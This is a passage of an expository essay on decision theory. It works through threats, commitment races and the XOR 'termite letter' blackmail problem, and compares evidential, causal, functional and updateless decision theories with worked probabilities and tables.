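| Blabbermouth | Reveals | Reveals | Refuse | −100 | −100 |
| Not-a-word | Stays silent | Stays silent | Refuse | 0 | 0 |
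| Blackmail | Stays silent | Reveals | Pay | 10 | −10 |

Only blackmail earns him anything, so he chooses it. She pays, so he never has to reveal the affair. Armstrong points out that the baron could threaten to burn down his own palace as well, because the harm to himself doesn't matter if he never has to carry out the threat. *Nations have been known to bluff*, a blog's extract from Thomas Schelling's book *Arms and Influence*, similarly argues that if the other side believes a deterrent threat, it may not matter much how badly carrying it out would hurt the person who made it. Pedestrians who cross against the lights deter trucks this way.

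But this holds only if the threat is almost certain to work. By the formula for q, the baron needs a 91% chance of payment when revealing the affair costs him 100. If the palace brings his cost to 10,000, he needs 99.9%, so a threat that would be ruinous to carry out is safe only for someone who can predict the victim very well.

The plan works only if the baron can respond to the countess's decision, commit to a tactic beforehand, and convince her that he has committed. He must also be right that she will treat his tactic as a fixed fact. Yudkowsky calls this position a "superior epistemic vantage". The baron asks how she would respond to each of his tactics, but she doesn't ask how he would respond to each of hers. The predictor in Newcomb's problem has the same advantage over the person choosing the boxes.

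Two people can't both have this advantage over each other, because each would have to be right that the other treats their tactic as fixed. But a third person can have it over the baron. The countess's brother, the Archduke of Respectability, might announce that he will shoot the baron if the baron blackmails her. If the baron has to treat that threat as fixed, his best tactic is to leave her alone. The model doesn't cover how anyone gets into this position. Armstrong warns that the simple programs he wrote for the two characters work when paired with each other but may do badly, or run forever, against anyone else.

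### Committing first

The first commenter to reply to Armstrong asked why the countess couldn't have committed to never giving in to blackmail. Another answered, "Who precommits first wins." If the baron has already committed himself, the countess only hurts herself by committing to refuse. If she commits first and he knows it, he has no reason to threaten her.

We can see why the baron has to know by supposing that each must decide whether to commit without seeing what the other has done. The baron's payoff comes first in each cell:

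| | Countess remains free to pay | Countess commits to refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Baron commits to blackmail | 10, −10 | −100, −100 |
| Baron doesn't commit | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The countess never gains by committing here. If the baron has committed, she loses another 90 by committing too, and if he hasn't, it makes no difference. Her commitment helps only if he learns of it in time to change his plans. The baron has a similar problem, since he gains 10 if she is free to pay and loses 100 if she isn't.

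Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that this gives agents a reason to commit as early as they can if they look only at the consequences of their options and don't care whether somebody's malice produced those options. He calls such agents bullies, because they threaten anyone who might give in and is unlikely to retaliate, and cowards, because they usually give in to credible threats. Each therefore does well by committing before the other. But an agent that hurries may commit before finding out what the other has done, and then both can end up in the cell where each loses 100. A forum post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, also raises the case in which both sides commit without knowing what the other has done, and treats it as a gap in the idea that commitments are enough to stop threats.

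Some of Armstrong's commenters doubted that there is any such thing as committing first. A computer program's code already fixes how it will respond to every threat, so a program that refuses blackmail doesn't need to make a separate commitment when a threat appears. One commenter suggested that whenever you wish you had committed to an act, you should simply do it, which is very close to updateless choice. This rule removes the need to act early, but the baron must still be able to discover the countess's policy before he binds himself. He can if he is able to read her code, though he may think she is bluffing if he has only her word for it.

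The commenter who raised the question also proposed a more careful policy than always refusing. The countess should refuse anyone who would have left her alone if she were sure to refuse, and pay anyone who would have threatened her anyway. This fits the comparison between r and s. Refusing doesn't deter somebody who threatens payers and refusers equally often, so paying him is better for her whenever d is less than h. But the baron could then profit by becoming someone who makes threats regardless. The commenter added an exception for this case: the countess should also refuse anyone who became that way, or whom somebody else made that way, in order to exploit her willingness to pay. To apply the exception, she needs to know how the baron came to be making the threat, and Kokotajlo's agents ignore that kind of history.

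## Working out what each theory says about the termite letter

The termite letter began as a problem about the stock market. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) imagined an AI agent that has made a fortune trading shares. It hears rumours about the chief executive of a company it has invested in, and puts the chance of a scandal at 0.4%. A scandal would force the executive to resign and cost the agent $150 million. A researcher with a reputation for honesty has the agent's source code, can predict its responses perfectly, and has found out whether the scandal is real.

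The researcher sends the agent a message only if either there is no scandal and the agent would pay $100 million on receiving it, or there is a scandal and the agent wouldn't pay. The message explains this rule and asks for the money, but doesn't reveal whether there is a scandal.

Soares and Fallenstein called this the evidential blackmail problem. An agent following EDT reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, and if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million, so it pays. Since there is a 99.6% chance of no scandal, the researcher almost always collects. On average, a policy of paying loses 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million, while a policy of refusing loses 0.004 × $150 million = $600,000.

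The problem was meant to overcome a defence of EDT by the philosopher Ellery Eells, who argued that agents with enough self-knowledge usually stop treating their own acts as evidence. The same paper has a companion problem for CDT, in which the researcher releases a destructive computer virus only if the agent would pay to deactivate it. That case works much like mechanical blackmail.

The termite version dates from March 2017, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares worked, announced *Cheating Death in Damascus*. MIRI's *New paper* (2017) describes XOR blackmail as a new decision problem. Yudkowsky and Soares used the same version later that year and credited it to Soares and Fallenstein. *The Journal of Philosophy* published a revised version of the paper by Soares and Levinstein in 2020. The termite version replaced a scandal with an infestation and cut the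 demand from two-thirds of the possible loss to a thousandth of it. The size of the demand matters a lot if the predictor can be wrong.

### The rule and the four cases

According to the letter, the predictor has sent it if and only if exactly one of these is true:

1. The house has no termites, and the owner will pay $1,000 on receiving the letter.
2. The house has termites, and the owner will not pay on receiving the letter.

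The two statements can't both be true, so a letter comes whenever either of them is. Neither paper gives a prior chance of termites, so we can go on using 1%. That leaves four combinations of termites and letter, each of which is possible for only one kind of owner:

| | Owner it can happen to | Chance for that owner | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter, no termites | One who would pay | 99% | $1,000 |
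| Termites, no letter | One who would pay | 1% | $1,000,000 |
| Letter and termites | One who would refuse | 1% | $1,000,000 |
| Neither | One who would refuse | 99% | $0 |

The rule works like a staircase light with a switch at the top and another at the bottom, wired so that the light is on when exactly one switch is up. Someone at the bottom who sees that the light is on and her own switch is up can tell that the top switch is down. But if she flips her switch, the top switch stays down and the light goes out.

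An owner's willingness to pay and the presence of termites are correlated through a common effect, the letter, whereas petting and illness in the kitten example were correlated through a common cause. Before any letter arrives, her willingness to pay is not evidence about whether she has termites. But both help determine whether she gets a letter, so once she has one, each becomes evidence about the other.

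### After the letter arrives

An owner who follows EDT conditions on the letter and on her act. Given that she has the letter and pays, the chance of termites is zero and she loses $1,000. Given that she has the letter and refuses, the chance is 100% and she loses $1,000,000. She therefore pays. Her probabilities are correct, because with a perfect predictor everyone who gets a letter and pays has a house without termites. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that any competent predictor who knows how she decides can keep taking her money by bringing her good news.

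An owner who follows CDT intervenes on the act. In the causal graph that Soares and Levinstein draw for her, arrows lead from the infestation and from her predisposition to the predictor's decision about the letter, and no arrow leads from her act back to the infestation. Write p for the probability she gives to termites once she has read the letter. Her expected losses are:

- Pay: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000
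- Refuse: p × $1,000,000

She refuses, because paying costs $1,000 more whatever p is. The value of p depends on what she expects to do. If she is certain that she will refuse, she can infer from the letter that she has termites, so p is 100%. If she thinks she is equally likely to pay or refuse, p stays at 1%, because infested and sound houses are then equally likely to receive a letter.

An owner who follows FDT chooses the output of her decision procedure for the input "a letter has arrived". In her graph, that output affects both her act and the prediction, and through the prediction it affects whether the letter comes, but it doesn't affect the termites. If the output is "pay", the letter comes when the house is sound, and if it is "refuse", the letter comes when the house is infested. She refuses because paying would change when she gets a letter without improving the house.

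The CDT and FDT owners both refuse to pay, but they disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. Suppose each has termites and has refused after receiving the letter. The CDT owner thinks that if she had paid, she would still have had the letter and the termites, and would have lost another $1,000, which means the perfect predictor would have been wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares see this belief as a hint of why CDT goes wrong in other problems, though it does no harm here. The FDT owner thinks that if she had paid, the predictor would have foreseen it and sent no letter, and she would still have had termites and lost $1,000,000.

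On the second answer, if there are termites, then by the FDT owner's own reckoning a policy of paying would have cost her nothing extra, because no letter would have come. She refuses only because that policy would cost her money if the house were sound, even though a refuser who holds a letter can infer that her house has termites. So her refusal depends on updateless choice as well as on logical counterfactuals. If she set her output and then conditioned on having received the letter, she would calculate a zero chance of termites for "pay" and a 100% chance for "refuse", and she would pay, as the EDT owner does.

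### Before the letter arrives

An owner who has heard the rumour but received nothing can compare the two policies directly. Her average losses are:

- Policy of paying: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990
- Policy of refusing: 0.99 × $0 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

The $990 difference is the $1,000 payment multiplied by the 99% chance that the house is sound, which is when a payer gets a letter. The termites add $10,000 to both totals. Soares and Levinstein's published equations include the $1,000 payment even when there are termites and no letter arrives, so with a 1% chance of termites they would give a difference of $1,000 and the same verdict.

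If 10,000 owners would pay and 10,000 would refuse, and 100 houses in each group have termites, the payers receive 9,900 letters and send the predictor $9.9 million, while the refusers receive 100 letters and send nothing. The letters go only to payers with sound houses and refusers with infested ones. Someone who interviewed only the recipients would therefore find that the payers had lost $1,000 each and the refusers $1,000,000 each, and might mistakenly conclude that paying works.

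*XOR Blackmail*, a set of lecture notes by Melas Kyriazi (2023), works through the same comparison with a 10% chance of termites, damage of 100 and a demand of 10. Before the letter arrives, paying costs 19 on average and refusing costs 10. After it arrives, paying costs 10 and, by the same reasoning, refusing costs 100. The ranking reverses even though the letter gives no information about how paying affects termites.

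EDT gives opposite advice before and after that reversal. Before the letter arrives, an owner who follows EDT expects a smaller loss if she is a refuser, and with our figures she would pay up to $990 for a binding commitment to refuse. Once it arrives, she would pay far more to be released from that commitment. An owner who follows CDT favors refusing at both times, whereas in mechanical blackmail she wanted to commit to refusing and then paid when the threat came. Schwarz's complaint about FDT, that it asks a victim to bear a loss for the sake of a policy, does not apply to refusing the termite letter, because paying would not prevent the damage.

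In MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an email exchange with Soares, an anonymous correspondent objected that the best strategy at the start is never to pay, but once a letter has come it is to pay. The owner even seemed able to get rid of her termites by deciding to pay, so the correspondent suspected that problems with perfect predictors are self-contradictory.

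Soares argued that paying is never best, because it has no effect on the termites. In his view, the owner controls only which pair of cases in the table is possible. If she is disposed to pay, letters come when the house is sound and each one costs her $1,000, whereas if she is disposed to refuse, they come when it is infested. He agreed that some of the cases she considers are impossible, but said this is true of every decision. A deterministic agent will do only one thing, so the other options it considers are impossible given a full enough description of the world.

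The impossible cases also affect what the predictor does. To decide whether to write to the owner of a sound house, the predictor has to imagine her holding the letter and work out her reply. If she would refuse, the letter would be false, so the predictor doesn't send it and the imagined situation never occurs.

This answers the charge of contradiction well, but it may not persuade a follower of EDT. She can agree that paying doesn't affect the termites and that people who refuse lose less on average. But given the letter, her expected loss is still $999,000 smaller if she pays.

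The philosopher David Lewis complained in 1981 that EDT recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news", meaning that it recommends acting to get good news instead of to make things better. His example was Newcomb's problem. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think the charge is right but the example is poor, partly because FDT also recommends taking one box, and for reasons other than getting good news. They think the termite letter supports the charge better, since CDT and FDT both recommend not paying.

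They prefer a case of their own that needs no unusual predictor. A coin toss has settled whether a prisoner will be tortured, and a red light is evidence that he will be. If he sees red, he can pay $1 to make any later light red, whatever the coin showed. His captors then erase his memory of the choice, so he never knows whether he is in the first round or the second. If he is someone who pays, a red light is weaker evidence of torture, so under EDT he should pay, even though the coin has already landed.

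### When the predictor can be wrong

Soares told his correspondent that the termite problem still works if the predictor is right 99% of the time. He thought it would probably work at 51% too, if termites were expensive enough relative to the payment. Yudkowsky and Soares leave the case of a fallible predictor to the reader as a trivial exercise.

Suppose the predictor always knows whether there are termites, but forecasts the owner's response correctly only with probability a, which is the same for payers and refusers, and for sound and infested houses. Suppose also that the owner's act provides no other evidence about termites. This second assumption would fail if, for example, she refused because she had just found sawdust under the stairs.

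Bayes' theorem gives the chance of termites once a letter has arrived. It is the chance of having both termites and a letter, divided by the total chance of a letter:

- If she pays: 0.01 × (1 − a) / [0.01 × (1 − a) + 0.99 × a]
- If she refuses: 0.01 × a / [0.01 × a + 0.99 × (1 − a)]

In the first line, an infested house gets a letter only if the predictor wrongly expects a refusal, which happens with probability 1 − a. In the second, an infested house gets a letter if the predictor correctly expects a refusal.

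At 90% accuracy, the first line gives 0.001 / 0.892, or about 0.1%, and the second gives 0.009 / 0.108, or about 8.3%. Of 10,000 refusers, 100 have termites, and 90 of those get a letter. The other 9,900 have sound houses, but the predictor wrongly expects 990 of them to pay and sends them letters too. So 90 of the 1,080 refusers with letters have termites. The other 990 have received a false letter from an honest predictor. There are more false letters than true ones because sound houses are so much more common than infested ones, even though the predictor is wrong about only 10% of them.

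A refuser who gets a letter at this accuracy therefore probably has no termites. EDT still tells her to pay, because even an 8.3% chance of losing $1,000,000 is an expected loss of $83,333. Paying has an expected loss of about $2,121, made up of the $1,000 payment and a 0.1% chance of termites. The same calculation at other accuracies gives:

| Predictor's accuracy | Chance of termites if she pays | Chance of termites if she refuses | Expected loss if she pays | Expected loss if she refuses |
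|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00% | 1.00% | $11,000 | $10,000 |
| 51% | 0.96% | 1.04% | $10,612 | $10,404 |
| 90% | 0.11% | 8.33% | $2,121 | $83,333 |
| 99% | 0.01% | 50.00% | $1,102 | $500,000 |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

At 50% the predictor is only guessing, so the letter carries no information and EDT refuses. EDT pays when refusing would raise the estimated chance of termites by more than the demand divided by the damage, which is 0.1 percentage points here. This happens when accuracy exceeds about 51.3%. At 51%, refusing raises the estimated chance by just under 0.08 points, so the owner refuses, but she would pay if termites cost more than about $1.26 million. Soares's guess about a predictor who is right 51% of the time was correct.

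The stock-trading agent is much harder to exploit. The researcher demands two-thirds of the possible loss, so EDT recommends paying only if refusing would raise the estimated chance of a scandal by at least about 67 percentage points. If that chance starts at 0.4%, the researcher has to be right about 99.8% of the time. In the termite version, the demand is so small compared with the damage that a predictor slightly better than a coin toss is enough.

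CDT and FDT refuse at every level of accuracy. The CDT owner still uses the same p for both acts. For the FDT owner, a policy of paying costs an average of $1,000 times the chance that a payer gets a letter, which is 0.99 × a + 0.01 × (1 − a). That is $990 with a perfect predictor, $892 at 90% and about $513 at 51.3%, where EDT begins to pay. A less accurate predictor takes less money from payers because fewer of its letters reach sound houses, but the average termite damage stays at $10,000 whether or not the owner pays.

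## Whether evidential decision theory can avoid paying

Some defenders of EDT argue that an owner who understood herself well enough would refuse to pay when she received the termite letter. Others could accept that she pays and deny that paying is a mistake, or could change the theory so that she chooses a policy instead of an act.

### The tickle defence

Philosophers call Eells's argument the tickle defence. In the kitten example, the parasite gets people to pet the kitten by making them want to. Someone who notices this desire, the "tickle", has already learned whatever petting would reveal about the parasite. Her chance of infection is 20% whether or not she pets the kitten, so EDT now recommends petting, which has an expected value of −19, compared with −20 for not petting.

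Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this defence works when a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. They add that the example was unfair to EDT, because in a population of EDT agents nobody would smoke, so smoking couldn't be correlated with the lesion.

But they hold that the defence doesn't stop the owner with the termite letter from paying, even if she has perfect self-knowledge. This is because, in the Bayes calculation for a fallible predictor, the chance of termites if she pays or if she refuses doesn't depend on how likely she thought she was to pay. Suppose the predictor is perfect and she is 99.9% sure that she is a payer. When she considers refusing, she has to conclude that she would then have been wrong about herself, because the predictor can't have been, and that the letter would mean she has termites.

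The defence would succeed against a predictor who could read her motives but couldn't foresee a last-minute change of mind. If she knew that her motives favoured paying, she could infer from the letter that her house was sound, whatever she did next. Refusing would then save her $1,000, so EDT would recommend it. But the problem describes a predictor who can follow her reasoning to its end, and who will therefore foresee this change of mind too.

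### Ratification

According to Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, several evidentialists, including Richard Jeffrey, tried to bring EDT closer to causal intuitions. Jeffrey's book *The Logic of Decision* is the classic statement of EDT. In its 1983 edition, he proposed that an agent should make only ratifiable choices, which are those she would still make after learning that she had decided on them.

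To apply the test, we have to distinguish deciding on an act from performing it. In Newcomb's problem, someone who has decided to take one box expects to find the million in it and would get another $1,000 by taking both, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. Two-boxing is ratifiable, because someone who has decided to take both boxes has no reason to switch.

For the termite letter, the result depends on what the predictor foresees. The table gives the owner's loss once she has the letter and has made up her mind:

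| Predictor foresees | Owner has decided to | Loss if she then pays | Loss if she then refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her act | Pay | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Her act | Refuse | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Only her decision | Pay | $1,000 | $0 |
| Only her decision | Refuse | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |

If the predictor foresees the act, paying is ratifiable and refusing isn't, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares think ratification can't keep an evidential decision theorist from paying. If the predictor foresees only the decision, the reverse is true. Their reading, that the predictor foresees the act, fits the problem better because the letter is about whether she will pay, not whether she will decide to.

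Ratification has a more general difficulty. It rules out every option in some problems, which is why Isaacs and Levinstein doubt it. One of these problems gives *Cheating Death in Damascus* its title. A man must choose between two cities, and Death, who predicts people well, will be waiting in the one he chooses. As soon as he decides on either city, the other looks safer, so ratification rules out both.

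### Giving paying a probability of zero

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the only way to keep an EDT owner from paying is to make her certain that she won't. EDT can't evaluate an act with zero probability, because there is nothing to condition on, so refusing would be the only option left. With a perfect predictor, if her probability of paying is above zero, the $1,000 figure applies again and she pays.

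Their objection to this remedy draws on the philosopher James Joyce. If EDT agents do well only when somebody else has worked out the best act and convinced them that they will choose it, EDT can't be the correct theory of rational choice. Certainty can also lead an agent to choose the worse option. An EDT agent who is certain she will take $1 instead of $100 can't evaluate taking the $100, so she takes the $1.

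The usual reply is that an agent should never be so certain of what she will do, since a cosmic ray might strike her brain and make her do the opposite. Yudkowsky and Soares respond with a choice between $1 and $100 in which anyone affected by such a ray needs a $1,000 hospital check-up. An EDT agent who believes that she almost always takes the $1 will see taking the $100 as a sign that she has been hit, for a net loss of $900. She therefore takes the $1, which confirms her belief. CDT and FDT agents take the $100.

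### Which people to compare

A defender of EDT may do better to accept that the owner pays. Once the letter arrives, only two of the four combinations of termites and letter remain possible, and paying is evidence for the better one. Among people who receive the letter, payers lose $1,000 and refusers lose $1,000,000. Critics instead compare payers with refusers among everyone who has heard the rumour, where payers lose $990 more on average.

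The defender has a principled reason to count only the recipients, because they share the owner's evidence. The same principle explains EDT's advice in other cases. In the ordinary Newcomb problem, all players have the same evidence, and the one-boxers leave richer. When both boxes are transparent, an agent who sees the million shares evidence only with others who see it, and among them the two-boxers leave with an extra $1,000. So the defender can cite the wealth of one-boxers without having to count everyone who has heard the termite rumour.

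Followers of CDT group people by what their acts can't affect. Isaacs and Levinstein describe their answer to the wealthy one-boxers: among people whose opaque box is full, two-boxers do better, and among people whose box is empty, two-boxers also do better. To group owners in the same way by the state of their houses, we need a fallible predictor, because a perfect one never sends a letter to a payer with termites or a refuser without them. Here are the recipients at 90% accuracy, starting from 10,000 payers and 10,000 refusers:

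| | Payers with letters | Their average loss | Refusers with letters | Their average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound house | 8,910 | $1,000 | 990 | $0 |
| Infested house | 10 | $1,001,000 | 90 | $1,000,000 |
| All recipients | 8,920 | $2,121 | 1,080 | $83,333 |

Refusers do $1,000 better in each type of house but far worse overall, because a much larger share of them have termites. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. If doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, the patients who take it may die more often than those who don't, even if it helps both the mildly and the severely ill. A doctor who understood this would prescribe the drug, and by analogy the owner should refuse. The defender can reply that the doctor learns nothing new about how ill the patient is by prescribing the drug, while the owner does learn something about her house by refusing.

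Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to argue from how much people gain in practice, rather than from the fact that refusing is better in every row. They point out that theories differ in how they construct the alternatives, and so in what it means for one act to be better in every case. As Schwarz describes their view, a pattern of behaviour is rational if it is good for the agent. A pattern covers the occasions when no letter comes as well as those when one does, so this test supports counting everybody who has heard the rumour.

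An owner who thinks she is choosing a single act needn't accept that test. But before the letter arrives, EDT itself recommends committing to refuse, and its defenders have to explain why she should abandon that plan after reading the letter, when she has learned nothing about what paying would do.

### Updateless EDT

An updateless follower of EDT keeps to the plan. In the formula that MacDermott and colleagues give for updateless EDT, the agent conditions on her policy and leaves out her observation. They explain that she has to make both changes to act as she would have wanted to commit herself to acting. We can check this on the termite letter by making one change at a time, assuming that before any letter arrives she thinks she is equally likely to be a payer or a refuser:

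| What she conditions on | Expected loss from paying | Expected loss from not paying |
|---|---|---|
| Act and letter | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Policy and letter | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Act alone | $1,000 | $19,802 |
| Policy alone | $10,990 | $10,000 |

The first row is ordinary EDT. Choosing a policy makes no difference if she still conditions on the letter. Ignoring the letter isn't enough either if she conditions on the act, because only people with sound houses send the predictor money. Learning that she will pay is therefore good news even before she looks in her mailbox. She refuses only in the last row. Refusing does better there by $1,000 times the chance that the house is sound, so she would refuse at any prior chance of termites below 1.

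Updateless EDT needs no logical counterfactuals. An owner could learn everything it requires by watching how payers and refusers fare, as long as she included those who got no letter. MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, because the two seem to disagree only about problems that philosophers doubt are well defined, such as the smoking lesion.

The change gives up much of EDT's appeal, which was its advice to choose the act that would be the best news given everything you know. The updateless owner can infer from the letter and her own policy that she has termites. She also accepts that recipients who pay never have them, but she still refuses. She would leave a visible $1,000 in the transparent box, and if Schwarz's blackmailer were reliable enough, she would face ruin rather than pay $1.

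She also needs a rule for how much knowledge to set aside. Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory, as Isaacs and Levinstein summarise it, recommends the act a person would have committed herself to when her life began. Few people could say what they would have wanted then, but in the termite case it is enough to go back to the day before the letter arrived.

### Whether the owner might be a simulation

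Ordinary EDT might reach the same verdict without ignoring the letter if the owner doubted that she was the real recipient. Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, starts by supposing that a predictor may forecast people's choices by simulating them. A simulated owner mustn't be able to tell that she is simulated, or her reply might differ from the real owner's and be useless as a forecast. So anyone reading the letter should allow that she may be simulated. Treutlein argues that this uncertainty makes her reasoning "more updateless", because she doesn't yet know her position in the problem.

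The idea can lead CDT to recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, consider an agent who thinks she is equally likely to be real or simulated. If she is simulated, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. If she is real, it costs her $1,000. The expected gain from one-boxing is therefore 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* adds that a small chance of being simulated would be enough, since the million is a thousand times the sum at risk. By this calculation, the chance only has to be above about 0.1%.

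A simulated owner has less power in the termite problem, because her reply determines whether the real owner gets a letter but has no effect on whether the house has termites. The simulation matters to EDT because it changes what an owner can infer from reading a letter.

To see how, suppose that the predictor always runs one simulation of her reading the letter, and then sends a real letter if it would be true. Suppose also that a simulated owner wants to keep the real owner's losses down. These are the readings that take place:

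| | Sound house (99%) | Infested house (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay | One simulated, one real | One simulated |
| She would refuse | One simulated | One simulated, one real |

She now reads a letter at least once in every case, and philosophers disagree about what she should infer from reading one. The dispute comes from the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters wake a woman once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and make her forget each waking. "Halfers" think that when she wakes, she should still give heads a probability of 1/2, because she was bound to wake at least once. "Thirders" say 1/3, because tails produces twice as many wakings.

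A halfer who reads a termite letter was certain to read one, so her probability of termites stays at 1%. As before the letter, her expected loss is $10,990 if she pays and $10,000 if she refuses, so she refuses.

A thirder weights each possibility by the number of times she reads the letter in it. If she pays, there are two readings in a sound house and one in an infested house, so the chance of termites is 0.01 / (0.01 + 2 × 0.99), or about 0.5%. If she refuses, it is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.99), or about 2%. Her expected loss is $6,020 if she pays and $19,802 if she refuses, so she pays. She would refuse if the predictor ran at least 20 simulations each time, because the single real letter would make little difference to the count.

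Treutlein's description is therefore right for both halfers and thirders, since even the thirder's estimates are much closer together than 0% and 100%. But with one simulation, only the halfer keeps her money. Cooper and colleagues combine CDT with thirding and prove that, under certain conditions, the policy that looks best in advance is among those this combination allows. Thirding therefore suits CDT, but it leads this EDT owner to pay.

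The approach also depends on how the predictor works. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* argues that a reliable predictor is almost certainly a reliable simulator, because if it couldn't reproduce one of an agent's mental processes, the agent could use that process to make unpredictable choices. That may be true of near-perfect predictors, but a predictor needs to be right only slightly more than half the time to get money from an EDT owner. It could manage that by looking at how she answered earlier letters, and she would then have no simulation to wonder about. Cooper and colleagues mention one possible solution, that an agent might identify with anything sure to act exactly as she does, even a prediction in someone else's mind, but this wouldn't cover a rough guess based on old letters.

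The assumption that a simulated owner cares about the real one is also doubtful, because a simulation that will end in a moment has no house to protect. The article on simulation-aware CDT acknowledges uncertainty about this assumption.

### Managing the news

Isaacs and Levinstein designed their case of the prisoner and the red light to show that EDT recommends managing the news. A fair coin is tossed, and the prisoner will be tortured if it lands tails. In each of two rounds he sees a light, which has a 90% chance of being red after tails and a 10% chance after heads, and is otherwise green. When he sees red, he can pay $1 to make any later light red. He then forgets what he chose. He is certain that he will decide the same way every time.

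Take 1,000 prisoners whose coin landed heads and 1,000 whose coin landed tails:

| | Red lights after tails | Red lights after heads | Share of red lights that mean torture | Prisoners tortured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays | 1,800 | 200 | 90% | 1,000 |
| Everybody pays | 1,890 | 290 | 86.7% | 1,000 |

Paying adds 90 meaningless red lights to each group, which makes a red light weaker evidence of torture but leaves the number of tortured prisoners unchanged. A prisoner who follows EDT sees a red light and calculates that his chance of torture is about 3.3 percentage points lower if he is someone who pays. He may have to pay twice, but paying is still worth it to him if torture is at least as bad as losing about $60. A prisoner who follows CDT or FDT keeps the money.

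Isaacs and Levinstein compare the prisoner to a migraine sufferer who gets a warning from a biotech company the day before each attack. For an extra fee, the company will also send her false alarms, so that each warning is less worrying. EDT wouldn't recommend paying for future false alarms, since her risk of migraines would be the same. But someone who has just received a warning would be glad to learn that she had paid for false alarms in the past. The prisoner pays now to get that kind of evidence about what he did earlier.

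They prefer this case to Newcomb's problem partly because one-boxers usually end up rich, which makes it hard to call them foolish. Any sensible decision theory does best by its own standard, so in their view a good argument against one has to make that standard look foolish. The prisoners who pay are tortured as often as those who don't and have less money, so here the argument from wealth counts against EDT. The tickle defence doesn't help EDT, because the colour of the second light depends on what the prisoner does, not on how he feels.

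The case also improves on one where EDT recommends paying $1 not to learn what is in Newcomb's opaque box. An EDT agent who knew the contents would take both boxes, so a good predictor would have left the opaque one empty. If she stays ignorant, she will take only the opaque box, so she gets something for her dollar, whereas the prisoner has no later decision to protect in this way.

A defender of EDT could appeal to the Relevance Limiting Thesis, which says the prisoner should treat "I see red now" as evidence only that he sees red at least once. His chance of torture is then about 84% whether or not he pays, and EDT recommends keeping the dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein reply that most philosophers reject this thesis, and they change the case so that the thesis no longer matters. They add a second coin that makes one of the two lights bright and the other dim, so the prisoner never has the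 same experience twice. On all the major views about self-location, the chances of torture are then 86.7% and 90%.

The same device would make some halfers pay in the simulated termite case. Suppose a coin decides which of the two letters, simulated or real, is on blue paper and which is on white. A halfer who relies on the Relevance Limiting Thesis is then not certain to see a blue letter in every case. When she sees one, her chances of termites become the thirder's 0.5% and 2%, so she pays.

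Defenders can also question whether EDT is ostrich-like. Isaacs and Levinstein report that the philosopher Arif Ahmed would call a theory ostrich-like if it recommended manipulating one's beliefs directly, such as by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine. They agree that EDT doesn't recommend the pill, but they think paying to dilute a warning is foolish whatever we call it. Defenders could instead revise the theory. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that ratification would probably change the verdict. Updateless EDT certainly would, because before the first light the chance of torture is 50% under either policy, and only the policy of paying costs money.

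## Checking a hypothesis that fits every observation

If the predictor is never wrong, every recipient of the termite letter who paid had a sound house, and every recipient who refused had termites. These cases fit the statement that the letter is always true, and also the stronger statement that refusing a letter causes termites. No future letter will contradict either statement, but the second also implies that payers would have had termites if they had refused, which is false.

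*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) gives an imaginary example of such a mistake. The Aition tribe performs a ritual before dawn every day, believing that otherwise a vindictive god would stop the sun from rising. They have never missed a day, so they have never seen a morning that could prove them wrong. The paper contrasts them with a colonial governor in India who paid a bounty for dead cobras. Local people began breeding cobras for the money, and many of the snakes escaped. The governor learned that the bounty had been a mistake because it led to a growing number of snakes, which his belief couldn't explain.

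An owner who always pays is in the tribe's position. She never finds termites after paying. She does find them in some houses for which no letter came, but she can tell herself that she had no chance to pay for those. The tribe could test its belief by sleeping in one morning, but if the owner experiments by refusing to pay, she gets letters only for infested houses, so the experiment seems to prove that she was right to pay.

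### Ten thousand rounds

Suppose that she varies her answer instead. She plays 10,000 rounds, each with a different house and a 1% chance of termites. In every round she tosses a fair coin. On heads she will pay if a letter comes, and on tails she will refuse. The predictor foresees each toss and writes only if the letter would be true. With average luck, the rounds divide like this:

| | Termites | No termites |
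|---|---|---|
| Heads (she would pay) | 50 rounds, no letter | 4,950 rounds, letter |
| Tails (she would refuse) | 50 rounds, letter | 4,950 rounds, no letter |

She receives 5,000 letters, and pays in response to 4,950 of them and refuses the other 50. The house has termites in all 50 cases where she refuses and in none where she pays.

At least two causal graphs fit the letter rounds. In one, which we can call the punishment graph, refusing causes the termites. In the other, the selection graph, the termites and the prediction jointly cause the letter:

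- Punishment graph: answer → termites
- Selection graph: answer ← coin → prediction → letter ← termites

A graph with an arrow from termites to the answer, which would mean that an infestation makes people stubborn, would also fit the observations. *Bayesian Causal Induction* (2011) asks how to learn from experience whether X causes Y or Y causes X when both hypotheses give the same probability to every combination of their values.

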